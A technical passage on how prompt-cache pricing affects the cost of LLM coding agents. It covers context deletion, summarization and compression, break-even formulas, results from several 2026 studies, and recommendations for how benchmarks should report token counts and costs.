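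Real costs vary between identical runs too. In the late-flights experiment, Hermes cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09 in three attempts at the same job. Across 25 pairings of agent and model, the most expensive of three runs typically cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest. Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. When Liu and Han repeated all 45 difficult tasks with two models in three harnesses, the average cost per task changed by 7 to 32 percent, though the harnesses stayed in the same order.

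On Claude Opus 5, B costs 26 percent more than A, a difference within that range, so a single evaluation of 45 tasks might put them in the wrong order even with correct prices. Caching failures are much easier to detect. Claude Code's three runs on DeepSeek V4 Flash cost between $1.21 and $2.95, and even the cheapest cost more than any run by the other five agents.

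## Does shortening the context still save money when cached text is cheap?

Shortening an agent's prompts often raises its bill at today's cache prices. Cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price or less, but removing some of it makes the provider process everything after it again at full price or more. For this reason, agent B from the previous section costs more than agent A on Claude Opus 5, even though it sends a third as much text. Shortening still saves money when a harness removes a lot of text early in a long run, or shortens a text once before caching it. It can also help an agent solve more tasks, which may justify a higher bill.

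### Three ways to shorten a prompt

Developers call the text in a prompt the model's context. A harness may shorten the context to save money or to stay within the context window, the longest prompt the model accepts.

The simplest way to shorten the context is deletion, also called masking, in which the harness replaces old tool results with a short note. In summarization, a model condenses the older turns and the harness replaces them with the summary. Prompt compression removes the less informative words or sentences from a text, often the instructions or documents at the start of the prompt.

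Each method changes the prefix if the provider has already cached the text, so the provider can't reuse anything it stored after the change.

### When a deletion pays for itself

Suppose the harness deletes D tokens that have S cached tokens after them. Without the deletion, the next request would read those S tokens at the read rate r. With it, the provider has to write them again at the write rate w, which costs an extra (w − r)S once. Every request from then on has D fewer tokens to read, which saves rD. After n requests, the deletion has saved money if

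nrD > (w − r)S, which gives n > (w − r)S/(rD).

The table applies this to a deletion of 10,000 tokens with 20,000 cached tokens after them.

| Terms | Read rate | Write rate | Requests to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pricing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 23 |
| GPT-6.2 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.025 | 1.25 | 98 |

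Under flat pricing, every deletion saves money immediately, so results from a study that uses flat pricing will tend to favor deletion. As cache reads get cheaper, the same deletion takes longer to pay for itself. Large deletions near the end of the prompt pay off soonest because little text follows them. Deleting early in a run also leaves more requests over which to recover the cost, but the number of remaining turns is unknown.

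Deleting text doesn't incur the one-time cost if the cache has already expired. After a long pause, the provider has to process the whole prompt again anyway, so a harness that deletes text at that point saves money immediately. The same is true for an agent whose caching has failed.

Run A shows how much the deletion schedule matters. A rolling schedule deletes one tool result per turn and keeps the latest ten. A batched schedule waits until the prompt contains twenty tool results, then deletes the oldest ten at once. The next table assumes that the agent still takes 50 turns, that the notes left in place of deleted results take up no space, and that the provider reuses all cached text before the first change in the prompt.

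| Pricing | No deletion | Rolling | Batched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, flat | $15.38 | $9.53 | $10.88 |
| Grok 4.7, cache-aware | $1.79 | $2.26 | $1.44 |
| Claude Opus 5, cache-aware | $2.72 | $6.17 | $2.66 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, cache-aware | $2.65 | $9.29 | $3.13 |

Rolling deletion reduces the total input by 40 percent but more than doubles the cost on Opus 5. Each deletion removes 1,500 tokens, but the 18,000 cached tokens after them must be cached again, so it would need 138 requests to pay for itself. A batched deletion removes 15,000 tokens and needs about 17 requests. The batches fall at turns 21, 31 and 41, and only ten requests remain after the last one, too few to recover its cost. Without the last batch, the run would cost $2.60 on Opus 5.

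Deleting context saves more when long prompts carry a surcharge, as they do on Claude Haiku 5.5 above 100,000 tokens. The batched schedule keeps every prompt in run A below 65,000 tokens, which cuts the input cost on Haiku 5.5 by 35 percent, from 6.2 cents to 4.1 cents.

### Deletion in real agent runs

These calculations assume that the agent does the same work with less text in its context. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the agent can react to the shorter context. They ran mini-SWE-agent and Trae agent on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, both with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Trae agent has a file viewer and an editor as well as a command line.

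The deletion rules differed in four ways:

- **Content:** the model's reasoning, the tool results, or both together with the tool call.
- **Unit:** whole items, or tokens picked at random within them.
- **Amount:** from 25 to 100 percent.
- **Timing:** before the model had seen the result, or two turns later.

This gave 42 rules, half of them with the two-turn delay. The experiment had 9,400 runs, including 1,000 in which nothing was deleted. The researchers calculated each run's cost from its logs, once with flat pricing and once with a read rate of 0.1. Output cost five times as much as ordinary input.

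Under flat pricing, delayed deletion was cheaper than no deletion in 26 of the 42 combinations of rule and agent, and the saving was statistically significant in six. Under cache-aware pricing, the estimated cost was higher in all 42, and the increase was significant in 26. The table shows five of the combinations, with costs relative to the same agent without deletion. Without deletion, mini-SWE-agent solved 72.6 tasks on average and Trae agent 74.6.

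| Agent | Deleted after two turns | Flat cost | Cache-aware cost | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | All tool results | −29% | +20% | 69 |
| mini-SWE-agent | Half of all turns | −21% | +3% | 74 |
| Trae agent | Half the tokens of its reasoning | −26% | +9% | 75 |
| Trae agent | All tool results | +1% | +67% | 70 |
| Trae agent | Three quarters of all tokens | +273% | +394% | 60 |

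Deleting text from the context reduced the total number of tokens in 31 of the 42 combinations, by up to a third. But it increased the number billed at the full input price in all 42, to between 1.25 and almost 10 times the level without deletion.

When the harness deleted some tool results and kept others, agents reread the deleted material 1.5 to 5 times as often as the material still in the prompt. When it deleted all older tool results, Trae agent's typical run became 73 percent longer. The agent still solved 70 tasks, not significantly fewer than before, so the success rate alone would not have shown the extra work.

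Deleting results before the model had seen them was much worse. Trae agent solved no tasks when it never saw a tool result. When random tokens were missing, it sometimes treated the remaining fragments as corrupted files and tried to repair them.

Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues deleted text at random and at almost every opportunity. A more selective method might cause less rereading, and deleting less often would break the cache less often. Their cost model omits write premiums, which would make deletion look worse, and cache expiry, which could make it look better. They cite *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* by Weinberger and Hozez, a study based on actual bills in which removing 38 percent of tool-output tokens coincided with a 6.8 percent higher cost.

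### Less frequent deletion and summarization

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, tested methods that act more selectively. They compared five methods with leaving the context alone, using three open models in mini-SWE-agent on 201 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Two of the methods are the rolling and batched schedules from the run A example. The other three work as follows:

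- **Break-even deletion** removes all tool results except the latest ten, but only when the break-even formula predicts a saving. The harness estimates the number of remaining turns from earlier runs.
- **Summarization** condenses the older turns once 31 have accumulated.
- **Reflection** uses extra model calls to shorten individual tool results after they have been in the prompt for a short time.

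The table gives the change in cost compared with leaving the context alone, at a read rate of 0.1 and with no cache discount (r = 1). In both cases, there is no write premium and output costs four times as much as ordinary input.

| Method | Qwen3.6-27B, r = 0.1 | r = 1 | Qwen3-Coder, r = 0.1 | r = 1 | Qwen3.8-27B, r = 0.1 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling deletion | +116% | −19% | +87% | −25% | +76% | −24% |
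| Batched deletion | +5% | −22% | +12% | −4% | −14% | −33% |
| Break-even deletion | +3% | −26% | +2% | −21% | +7% | −21% |
| Summarization | +22% | −14% | +28% | +3% | −19% | −53% |
| Reflection | +36% | +4% | +31% | +7% | +29% | +2% |

The rolling result for Qwen3.6-27B is close to the 127 percent increase calculated for run A on Claude Opus 5. Rolling deletion also goes from a saving to a large loss for the two other Qwen models when cached text is cheap. It saves money only when the read rate reaches roughly 0.4 to 0.55, depending on the model.

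At a cache read rate of 0.1, not shortening the context was cheapest for two of the three models. Summarization was cheapest for Qwen3.8-27B, but it lowered the success rate by 7.8 percentage points. With no cache discount, the cheapest method was different for each model.

A cost ranking of such methods therefore holds only at particular prices. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compares five context strategies at four prompt limits, from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, on three sizes of the Nemotron-3 model. It reports one average dollar cost per task for each setting. Readers would need the token counts behind those costs, split into cached and uncached input, to know whether the ranking holds at a different price for cached reads.

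Yang and colleagues also compared costs across the range of current prices, using cache read rates from 0.025 to 0.1 and output prices four to six times the input price. None of the 33 combinations of method, model and harness they ran was cheaper at every price in that range than leaving the context alone.

The most promising results came from GLM-4.7-Flash, whose runs averaged 171 steps. In longer runs, a deletion has more requests over which to recover its cost. At a read rate of 0.1, break-even deletion cost 12.7 percent less than no deletion, and replacing old tool results with short extracts, such as file paths and test outcomes, saved 13 to 17 percent. At 0.025, however, the extracts raised the cost by 4 to 7 percent.

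### Extra turns can cancel the saving

To separate the cost of breaking the cache from the cost of extra work, Yang and colleagues took recorded runs that had no deletion and recalculated every prompt as if a deletion rule had applied. The agent's actions stayed the same in this replay, so any change in cost came from the deletion. They attributed the difference in cost between the replay and the real runs with deletion to changes in the agent's behavior.

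For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, rolling deletion raised the cost by 116 percent, and 90 of those percentage points came directly from the deletion. In SWE-agent, a fuller harness, the cost rose by 101 percent, and only about half of the increase came directly from the deletion. The agent took 116 steps per run instead of 92 and reran commands whose output the harness had deleted.

In the SWE-agent replay, batched and break-even deletion would have saved 14 to 22 percent if the agent had done the same work. But in the real runs they cost about 10 to 24 percent more than no deletion, because the agent took 23 to 28 extra steps. A harness developer who tests a deletion rule only on old logs could therefore expect a saving and get a higher bill. Separating the saving from the cost of extra steps is an accounting calculation, though, and doesn't prove that the missing text caused every extra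 step.

Shortening the context can raise costs even when it leaves the cache intact. Yang and colleagues cut long tool results to their first 1,400 and last 400 characters before adding them to the conversation. The harness never changed cached text, but runs grew from about 52 commands to 60 and cost 4 percent more at a cache read rate of 0.1.

They also tried the opposite approach, giving the agent about 14,000 tokens of relevant code at the start so that it would need fewer searches. This cut reading and searching by 18 to 34 percent in their main experiments but raised the cost by 33 to 42 percent, with no measurable gain in success. The added code was billed again at every turn, though at the cached price.

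Deleting that package partway through the run cut the cost by about a quarter compared with keeping it to the end. The harness replaced it with a list of code locations at the agent's first edit or eighth turn, whichever came first. The deletion was large and typically only about 4,500 tokens came after it, so by the break-even formula it needed about three requests to pay for itself.

### Deleting the model's reasoning

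The harness or the provider may leave a model's earlier reasoning out of later prompts. In *Think or Remember*, Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026) calculated how this changes the amount of computation, which is a guide to the provider's costs rather than the customer's bill.

When different deletion schedules were applied to 132 recorded runs of ScienceWorld, a text-based game of simple science experiments, the timing of deletions affected computation far more than the amount deleted. Keeping only the latest five blocks of reasoning shortened the prompts by 1.6 percent but took about four times as much computation as keeping everything. Each new turn pushed out an old block, so the server had to reprocess all the turns that followed that block. Deleting each block right after its turn kept computation within 2 percent of the amount needed to keep everything, because only a short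 reply followed the deleted text.

The result also depends on whether the server can reuse the keys and values of text the model wrote. For Qwen3-8B on ScienceWorld, deleting earlier reasoning took 1.74 times as much computation as keeping it if the server could reuse those keys and values. If the server reused only the keys and values of the prompt, the two policies took about the same amount. With no caching, deletion took 0.34 times as much. All three calculations used the same recorded replies.

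In TraceLab's logs, commercial models differed in this respect, so a deletion policy that saves computation with one model may waste it with another.

### Compressing a text once

Prompt compression avoids most of these problems if the harness compresses a text before caching it and reuses the short version. Many methods instead compress the text differently for each question, so the prefix changes every time.

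Suppose compression makes a prefix k times shorter, and a share h of requests find the full version in the cache. Caching the full text is cheaper than sending a newly compressed version each time if

hr + (1 − h)w < 1/k, which gives h > (w − 1/k)/(w − r).

Song (2026) derives this condition in *Cache-Aware Prompt Compression*. With r = 0.1 and w = 1.25, caching the full text costs less than threefold compression if at least 80 percent of requests hit the cache. With perfect caching, tailored compression is cheaper only if it makes the text more than ten times shorter, or more than 40 times shorter at Fable 5.2's read rate of 0.025.

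Song tested both approaches with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 customer-service tasks from the retail part of τ-bench. The target was to compress the instructions to a third of their original length.

| Approach | Cost per task | Compared with no compression | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | $0.124 | – | 36 of 50 |
| Compress once, then cache | $0.115 | −7.9% | 36 of 50 |
| Compress again for each request | $0.174 | +40.1% | 38 of 50 |

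Compressing the context again for each request nearly doubled the tokens written to the cache, from 0.87 million to 1.64 million. The first two approaches had the same success rate, which is encouraging, but with 50 tasks their true rates could differ by many percentage points.

The saving was larger for a company's internal assistant, whose prompts began with about 94,000 tokens, mostly tool descriptions. In a test of the full system, compressing once cut the total cost by 45.5 percent compared with the original setup and by 16 percent compared with caching alone. Cheaper prompts explain only part of the 45.5 percent, because the assistant also took 107 turns instead of 147. Tailored compression saved money here too, because it changed only the short system prompt and left the tool descriptions cached.

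Compressing too far can raise the cost again. For a document of about 12,000 tokens, each question cost $0.0057 with threefold compression and $0.0101 with fourfold compression. In Song's May 2026 tests, Anthropic's cache found prefixes of 4,000 tokens or more every time but often missed those of about 2,000. The fourfold version, at 3,119 tokens, seems to have fallen into the less reliable range.

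### When a shorter context solves more tasks

Long conversations can make an agent less accurate, so a shorter context may be worthwhile even if it costs more. *Parsing the Stream* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) introduces a task in which each file contains a number and the name of the next file. The agent has to follow the chain through 120 files and report the sum of the numbers.

| What the agent sees at each step | Correct | Cost per run |
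|---|---|---|
| Full history as one rebuilt prompt, not cached | 8 of 30 | $7.13 |
| Full history as a growing conversation, cached | 0 of 10 | about $1.06 |
| Compact view with a running total, plus the last five steps | 30 of 30 | $1.59 |
| Full history plus the agent's own running notes, cached | 30 of 30 | $0.97 |

The harness calculated the total in the compact view from the agent's log. Compared with the uncached history, the compact view is cheaper and far more accurate. Caching reverses the cost order but not the order of accuracy: the growing conversation costs a third less than the compact view and never gives the right answer. (The growing conversation came from an earlier version of the test with deliberate tool errors, so it isn't an exact match for the other three rows.)

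The running total seems to matter more than the short prompt. An agent that kept the full history and wrote a note at every step was as accurate as one with the compact view, and cheaper. An agent with a compact view but no total got only 4 of 10 runs right. The cheapest successful setup used about fifteen lines of code to add up the numbers and show the agent the total with its last five steps. It got all ten runs right at $0.67 per run.

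A compact view works only if the harness tracks the right quantity. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp changed the task so that the agent had to alternately add and subtract numbers, the agent got 3 of 10 runs right with the compact view and 6 of 10 with the full history, both with 60 files. When the agent kept its own notes, it adapted to the change and got 9 of 10 runs right with 120 files.

Other studies also found gains in accuracy. Yang and colleagues report that break-even deletion raised GLM-4.7-Flash's success rate by 7.8 percentage points, because far fewer runs filled the context window before they finished. An agent that fills its window this way cannot finish by keeping the full context, however cheap cached text is.

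Wisznia and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B several ScienceWorld tasks in a row. Starting each task with an empty conversation took about two thirds more computation than carrying the history forward, but the agent solved 30 of 96 later tasks instead of 17. Deleting earlier reasoning helped another model, gpt-oss-20b, solve 20 of 88 tasks instead of 3, but took an estimated 20 percent more computation. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, deleting earlier reasoning lowered four models' accuracy by 9 to 23 percentage points. Whether old text helps or distracts an agent depends on the task and the model.

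### Removing stored numbers instead of text

A provider could avoid the cost of breaking the cache by deleting old keys and values without changing the text. In *Cache Engineering for Agents*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a server that does this. When the harness marks an old tool result for removal, the model stops attending to that result's keys and values, but the server keeps those of all the later text. Because the server doesn't have to process the later text again, the one-time cost in the break-even formula disappears.

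This differs from deleting the text. The server computed the later keys and values while the old tool result was still in the context, so they may preserve some information from it.

Fu's team first tested ordinary ways of shortening the context on 100 web-research tasks with the model GPT-OSS-120B. Keeping only the latest twelve tool results in the prompt cost 1.85 times as much as keeping everything. Summarizing the prompt when it reached 48,000 tokens saved about 7 percent but lowered accuracy by five percentage points.

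They then compared their server with summarization at longer prompt lengths, using three models and four benchmarks. The server kept the keys and values of the latest twelve tool results and dropped the older ones. On average, it cost 27.7 percent less than summarization and scored 1.7 percentage points higher. With GPT-OSS-120B on SWE-bench Verified, the cost fell from 20 cents to 9.7 cents per task, and the success rate rose from 40 to 43.2 percent.

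These costs are calculated as if the provider charged only for the tokens whose keys and values remain in use. A company that runs an open model on its own servers can install the software and benefit directly. A customer who buys access from a provider can't get the same effect by editing prompts, because the provider has to support the removal and pass on the saving.

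## Which prices should a benchmark use, and what should it report?

The best main cost figure for comparing agents uses list prices from a stated date and each run's cache share. It comes closest to what a customer would pay to use the agent's harness, as long as the researchers check that the cache share reflects the agent and not the way they ran the experiment. Because other purposes call for other prices, a benchmark should also publish its token counts by type so that readers can recalculate the cost.

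### Flat prices

Flat pricing is the easiest method to reproduce. Anyone with the input and output token totals and the two list prices calculates the same cost, whether or not the cache worked during the run. It also works for harnesses whose records don't separate cached from uncached input.

The main fault of flat pricing is that it ignores the cache discount, which almost every user of a coding agent gets. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a benchmark of proactive behavior in long-lived agents, reports that the whole project cost about $3,550 at flat prices and $1,730 with cache discounts.

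The overstatement also differs between agents. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) priced the same 32 runs twice. In half of them the agent used its tools through a command line, and in the other half through MCP, a standard for connecting models to tools. The MCP runs cost 12 percent more at flat prices and 20 percent more with a 90 percent discount on cached input. (The two halves had different mixes of models, so neither figure shows which kind of tool use is cheaper.)

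### The run's own cache share

Pricing each run with its own cache share credits a harness for keeping its prefix stable, which saves its users money. It also shows when a harness breaks its own caching.

The drawback is that the measured share also depends on factors outside the harness. A gateway fault lowers it, and text that another run has just cached raises it. At Claude Opus 5's prices, writing text to the cache costs 12.5 times as much as reading it from there, so identical work can cost very different amounts.

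*Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (Cochran, 2026) compared four versions of a 709-page knowledge base in 960 agent runs. Cochran randomized the order of the runs so that a warm cache wouldn't consistently favor one version, then recalculated the costs assuming the cache was always cold and assuming it was always warm. The fully reorganized version, which cut the billed cost by 30 to 58 percent, was cheaper than the original under both assumptions.

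### A standard cache share

Applying each model's typical cache share works well for comparing models, because a gateway fault on the day of the test doesn't affect the result. The main drawback is that it hides real differences between harnesses. At a standard share of 90 percent, with the rest priced as ordinary input, agent A from the earlier comparison would cost $3.43 and agent B $1.58. A actually costs $2.72 and B $3.43, because B rewrites half of its prompt at every turn.

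The standard rate can also change, because Artificial Analysis bases its rates on recent measurements. A published cost can therefore change even if nobody has repeated the test or changed a price. If the standard rate rose from 90 to 95 percent, run A's cost would fall from $3.43 to $2.76.

### The actual bill

A bill is exact, and it includes charges that a formula may leave out. It is the right figure for a team that wants to know what its own evaluation cost.

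Other researchers will find a team's actual bill hard to reproduce because it depends on where and how the team bought access. For example, *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) ran its Claude and GPT models through a regional service on Amazon Bedrock that adds 10 percent to standard prices. Another team could use the same tokens and pay less.

The dollar amounts in an agent's own records may not match the bill either. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, recalculated all its costs from token counts because the recorded amounts didn't always include every model call.

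Some benchmarks have billing records for only some of their agents. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on analyzing biological images and marked which costs came from billing records and which were calculated from list prices. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Code cost $4.75 per run according to billing records, while Codex cost $0.87 at list prices. Codex's typical run used about twice as many input tokens as Claude Code's. Readers can't tell how much of the cost gap comes from the agents and how much from the two methods. Calculating both costs from tokens, and reporting the billed cost in a separate column, would show how much comes from each.

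### Batch prices

Benchmarks should report batch prices separately because batch service is slower. Bragg and colleagues exclude batch discounts and discounts for slower service tiers from AstaBench for this reason. A programmer waiting for a bug fix can't use an agent that takes two days to complete 50 turns, however little it costs.

The argument is weaker for offline work. If a company wants ten thousand documents sorted by Monday, it can wait some hours for the results, and standard prices overstate its bill. Leaving out the batch discount can also make the wrong system look cheaper. Suppose one system does a job in a single long request for $4.00 at standard prices, and run A does the same job for $2.72. In a batch, the single request costs $2.00 and becomes the cheaper option. Run A may not get the same saving, because its cache may expire between turns.

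A benchmark of offline work should report a batch cost for each system alongside the standard cost, but only from runs that the researchers made in batches. Estimating the batch cost by halving the standard cost would assume that caching worked as well in batches as in standard runs. The benchmark should also report how long each run took next to its cost.

### Measuring the cache share fairly

Yang and colleagues found several ways a measured cache share can mislead, and they propose a protocol to avoid them. The protocol starts with reporting uncached input, cached input and output separately, because the balance between them determines how a price change affects the total. In their runs, cached input made up 18 to 30 percent of the cost at a read rate of 0.025 and 90 to 95 percent with no discount.

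The next step is to count only the text that a run could have reused from its own earlier requests. Yang and colleagues compare each prompt, token by token, with the previous prompt in the same run and count the matching stretch at the start as cached. At turn 30 of run A, the first 66,000 of the prompt's 68,000 tokens match the prompt from turn 29.

Experiments that run at the same time can share a cache, which can distort their measured costs. In their test of giving agents relevant code at the start, Yang and colleagues ran several versions of each task side by side on one server. Versions whose prompts began identically could reuse text that another version had just stored. By the server's counts, the added code raised the cost by 8 percent, but the increase was 36 percent when they counted only each run's own reuse. When they repeated the test with a separate server for each version,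 the servers' counts gave an increase of 29 percent. The last two figures differ somewhat, but both show that 8 percent was far too low. The protocol therefore advises against running versions with shared prefixes side by side unless researchers correct for the sharing.

Researchers should also describe how the server caches text. Many servers store it in blocks and count a block as cached only if all of it matches. With blocks of 784 tokens, the server reported about 10 percent fewer cached tokens than a token-by-token count, which made the cost increase from rolling deletion appear to be 173 percent instead of 116 percent. Some servers also reuse the model's own replies. Counting those for Qwen3-Coder raised the cost increase from 87 to 98 percent.

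Repeating an evaluation shows how much an agent's measured cost varies by chance. Even with 201 tasks, two evaluations of the same agent typically differed in average cost by 4 to 5 percent. If each agent is evaluated only once, a 3 percent saving is therefore weak evidence that one costs less than the other.

Finally, the protocol calls for conclusions that cover a range of prices. Cost is linear in each of the read rate and the output price, so it is enough to compare methods at the four combinations of their lowest and highest values. A method that is cheaper at all four is cheaper everywhere in between. For example, agent A is cheaper than agent B at read rates of 0.025 and 0.1, so it is also cheaper at every rate between them.

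The protocol has limits when applied to commercial models. Yang and colleagues ran open models on their own servers and calculated costs from price ratios they chose, not from a provider's bills. Their count of reusable text doesn't account for expired caches, and a provider may charge for far fewer cache reads than the prompts would have allowed. Their main results also leave out write premiums, although a 25 percent premium didn't change their conclusions.

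For commercial models, both the reusable share and the share the provider reports are therefore worth publishing. If run A's prompts had a reusable share of 96 percent but the provider reported 30 percent, the harness would have kept its prefix stable, and the gap would have another cause, such as an expired cache, a gateway fault or a missing request for caching. For agent B, both figures would be 49 percent, because the harness changes the text. Comparing the two shares helps readers separate the harness's design from faults elsewhere, which largely removes the main objection to using a run's own cache share.

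### When cost records are missing

Missing records usually make an agent look cheaper than it was, so a benchmark that ignores the gaps rewards poor record-keeping. Stenstrom and colleagues try to prevent this in IB². Before testing a model on a hosted service, their protocol checks that the service returns token counts and a cost with every reply. If the usage records from the test are missing or contradict each other, they put that system's cost analysis on hold. As described earlier, they also exclude any system with an unrecorded failed request from the cost frontier.

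*AppSci-Bench* instead charges the full price for all input tokens when only the number of cached tokens is missing. This avoids understating the agent's cost but can greatly overstate it. Run A, for example, would cost $15.38 instead of $2.72 if its log lacked that number.

If an agent's total input is known but its cache count is missing, a range of possible costs would be fairer, because the missing count can change the cost only within fixed limits. An agent whose place on the frontier is the same at both limits can stay there. If a whole request is missing, the cost has no upper limit, because the request could have been any size. It is then better to withhold the cost, but the benchmark can still report the agent's accuracy.

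### A specimen report

The table shows what a benchmark could publish for run A, the worked example from earlier sections. Its token counts are calculated rather than measured.

| Item | Run A |
|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 5 |
| Provider route | Anthropic's own service, standard speed, no regional surcharge |
| Turns | 50 |
| Longest prompt | 108,000 tokens |
| Uncached input | 0 tokens |
| Cache reads | 2,842,000 tokens |
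| Cache writes | 108,000 tokens |
| Output, including reasoning | 25,000 tokens |
| Cache share reported by the provider | 96.3% |
| Reusable share, from comparing prompts | 96.3% |
| Cache lifetime | 5 minutes |
| Cache at the start | Empty |
| Pauses longer than the lifetime | None |
| Attempts | 1 |
| Requests with usage records | 50 of 50 |
| Price date | 1 December 2026 |
| Prices per million tokens | Input $5.00, cache read $0.50, cache write $6.25, output $25.00 |
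| **Flat total** | **$15.38** |
| **Cache-aware total** | **$2.72** |

A full benchmark would report these figures as averages per task, with the variation between repeated evaluations, and release the records of each turn as a file. It would also state the harness and its version, since a software update can break caching.

The host that serves a model can affect its accuracy as well as its cost. Stenstrom and colleagues ran the same version of Qwen3.6-27B through three hosts, and it scored 26, 62 and 68 out of 100. One host accepted at most four images per request, while some tasks needed thirteen. They ran the test only once on each host, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

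Benchmarks differ in which attempts they include in the cost. Lin and colleagues report costs for Frontier3DBench that cover only the final successful attempt at each task, so an agent that often fails before succeeding looks cheaper than it would be for a user. They do give the date of their prices, 30 October 2026, and the exchange rate they used for prices in yuan.

Lumer and colleagues' price list is a good model. It has separate columns for ordinary input, cached input, cache writes and output, and a note about Google's storage fee, which they calculated separately.

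Publishing both the prices and the token counts also lets readers check the calculation. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) lists GPT-5's cached input at a tenth of the ordinary price, but its formula charges a fifth. This may be only a misprint. At GPT-5's prices, run A would cost $0.74 with cached input charged at a tenth and $1.10 at a fifth, and a reader with the token counts could calculate either figure.

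### Repricing the run

To reprice run A, a reader multiplies each of the four token counts by its new price and adds the results. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, for example, the cache reads cost 2.842 × $0.20 = $0.57, the writes 0.108 × $10 = $1.08 and the output 0.025 × $40 = $1.00, for a total of $2.65.

| Change | Cost of run A |
|---|---|
| None | $2.72 |
| Claude Fable 5.2's prices | $2.65 |
| One-hour cache lifetime | $3.13 |
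| 10% regional surcharge | $2.99 |
| Read rate cut from 0.1 to 0.05 | $2.01 |

These figures show what the same tokens would cost. Another model would probably use a different number of tokens, partly because it might split the same text differently.

Recalculating a run's cost under different caching rules sometimes requires records of individual turns. If a run includes a ten-minute pause, its cached prefix expires under a five-minute lifetime but survives under OpenAI's thirty-minute minimum. Working out which cache writes would have become reads requires the time and prompt length of each turn, which the run's totals don't include.

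Surcharges for long prompts cause a similar problem. When Lin and colleagues had only a combined input count and it exceeded a surcharge threshold, they applied the surcharge to the upper end of their cost range. This is a sound way to handle missing detail, but the range can be wide. On Claude Haiku 5.5, run A's input would cost between 4.2 cents with no surcharge and 21 cents with the surcharge on every turn. The correct figure, calculated from the turn records, is 6.2 cents.

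### When a paper gives only total input

Many papers give only total input and output tokens. As with Codex's logs, readers can still calculate the lowest and highest possible cost by pricing all the input as cache reads, then all of it as cache writes.

Knowing the length of the longest prompt raises the lower limit. If the cache started empty and the provider doesn't reuse the model's replies, the agent must have paid at least the ordinary price once for every token in that prompt. The number of turns also helps, because the longest prompt is at least as long as the average one. Run A used 2.95 million input tokens over 50 turns, an average of 59,000 per prompt, so at least 59,000 tokens can't have been cache reads.

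| Published besides total input and output | Lowest cost of run A | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.10 | $19.06 |
| Number of turns | $2.37 | $19.06 |
| Longest prompt | $2.59 | $19.06 |
| Cache reads | $2.59 | $2.72 |
| Cache reads and cache writes | $2.72 | $2.72 |

A reader who believes that caching worked can make a narrower estimate. Yang and colleagues' runs had cache shares of 94 to 98 percent. Shares in that range would put the cost of run A between $2.44 and $3.12 if the agent wrote the rest to the cache. This is a guess about a typical run, and it would be badly wrong if caching failed. If the paper also gives the billed amount, the reader can calculate the cache share instead of guessing.

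Total input alone often isn't enough to tell which of two agents is cheaper. If we know only that agent B used 1 million input tokens, its cost could be anywhere from $1.13 to $6.88, which overlaps heavily with agent A's range. Knowing the number of cache reads for each agent as well narrows B's range to between $3.42 and $4.06 and A's to between $2.59 and $2.72, which is enough to show that A is cheaper.
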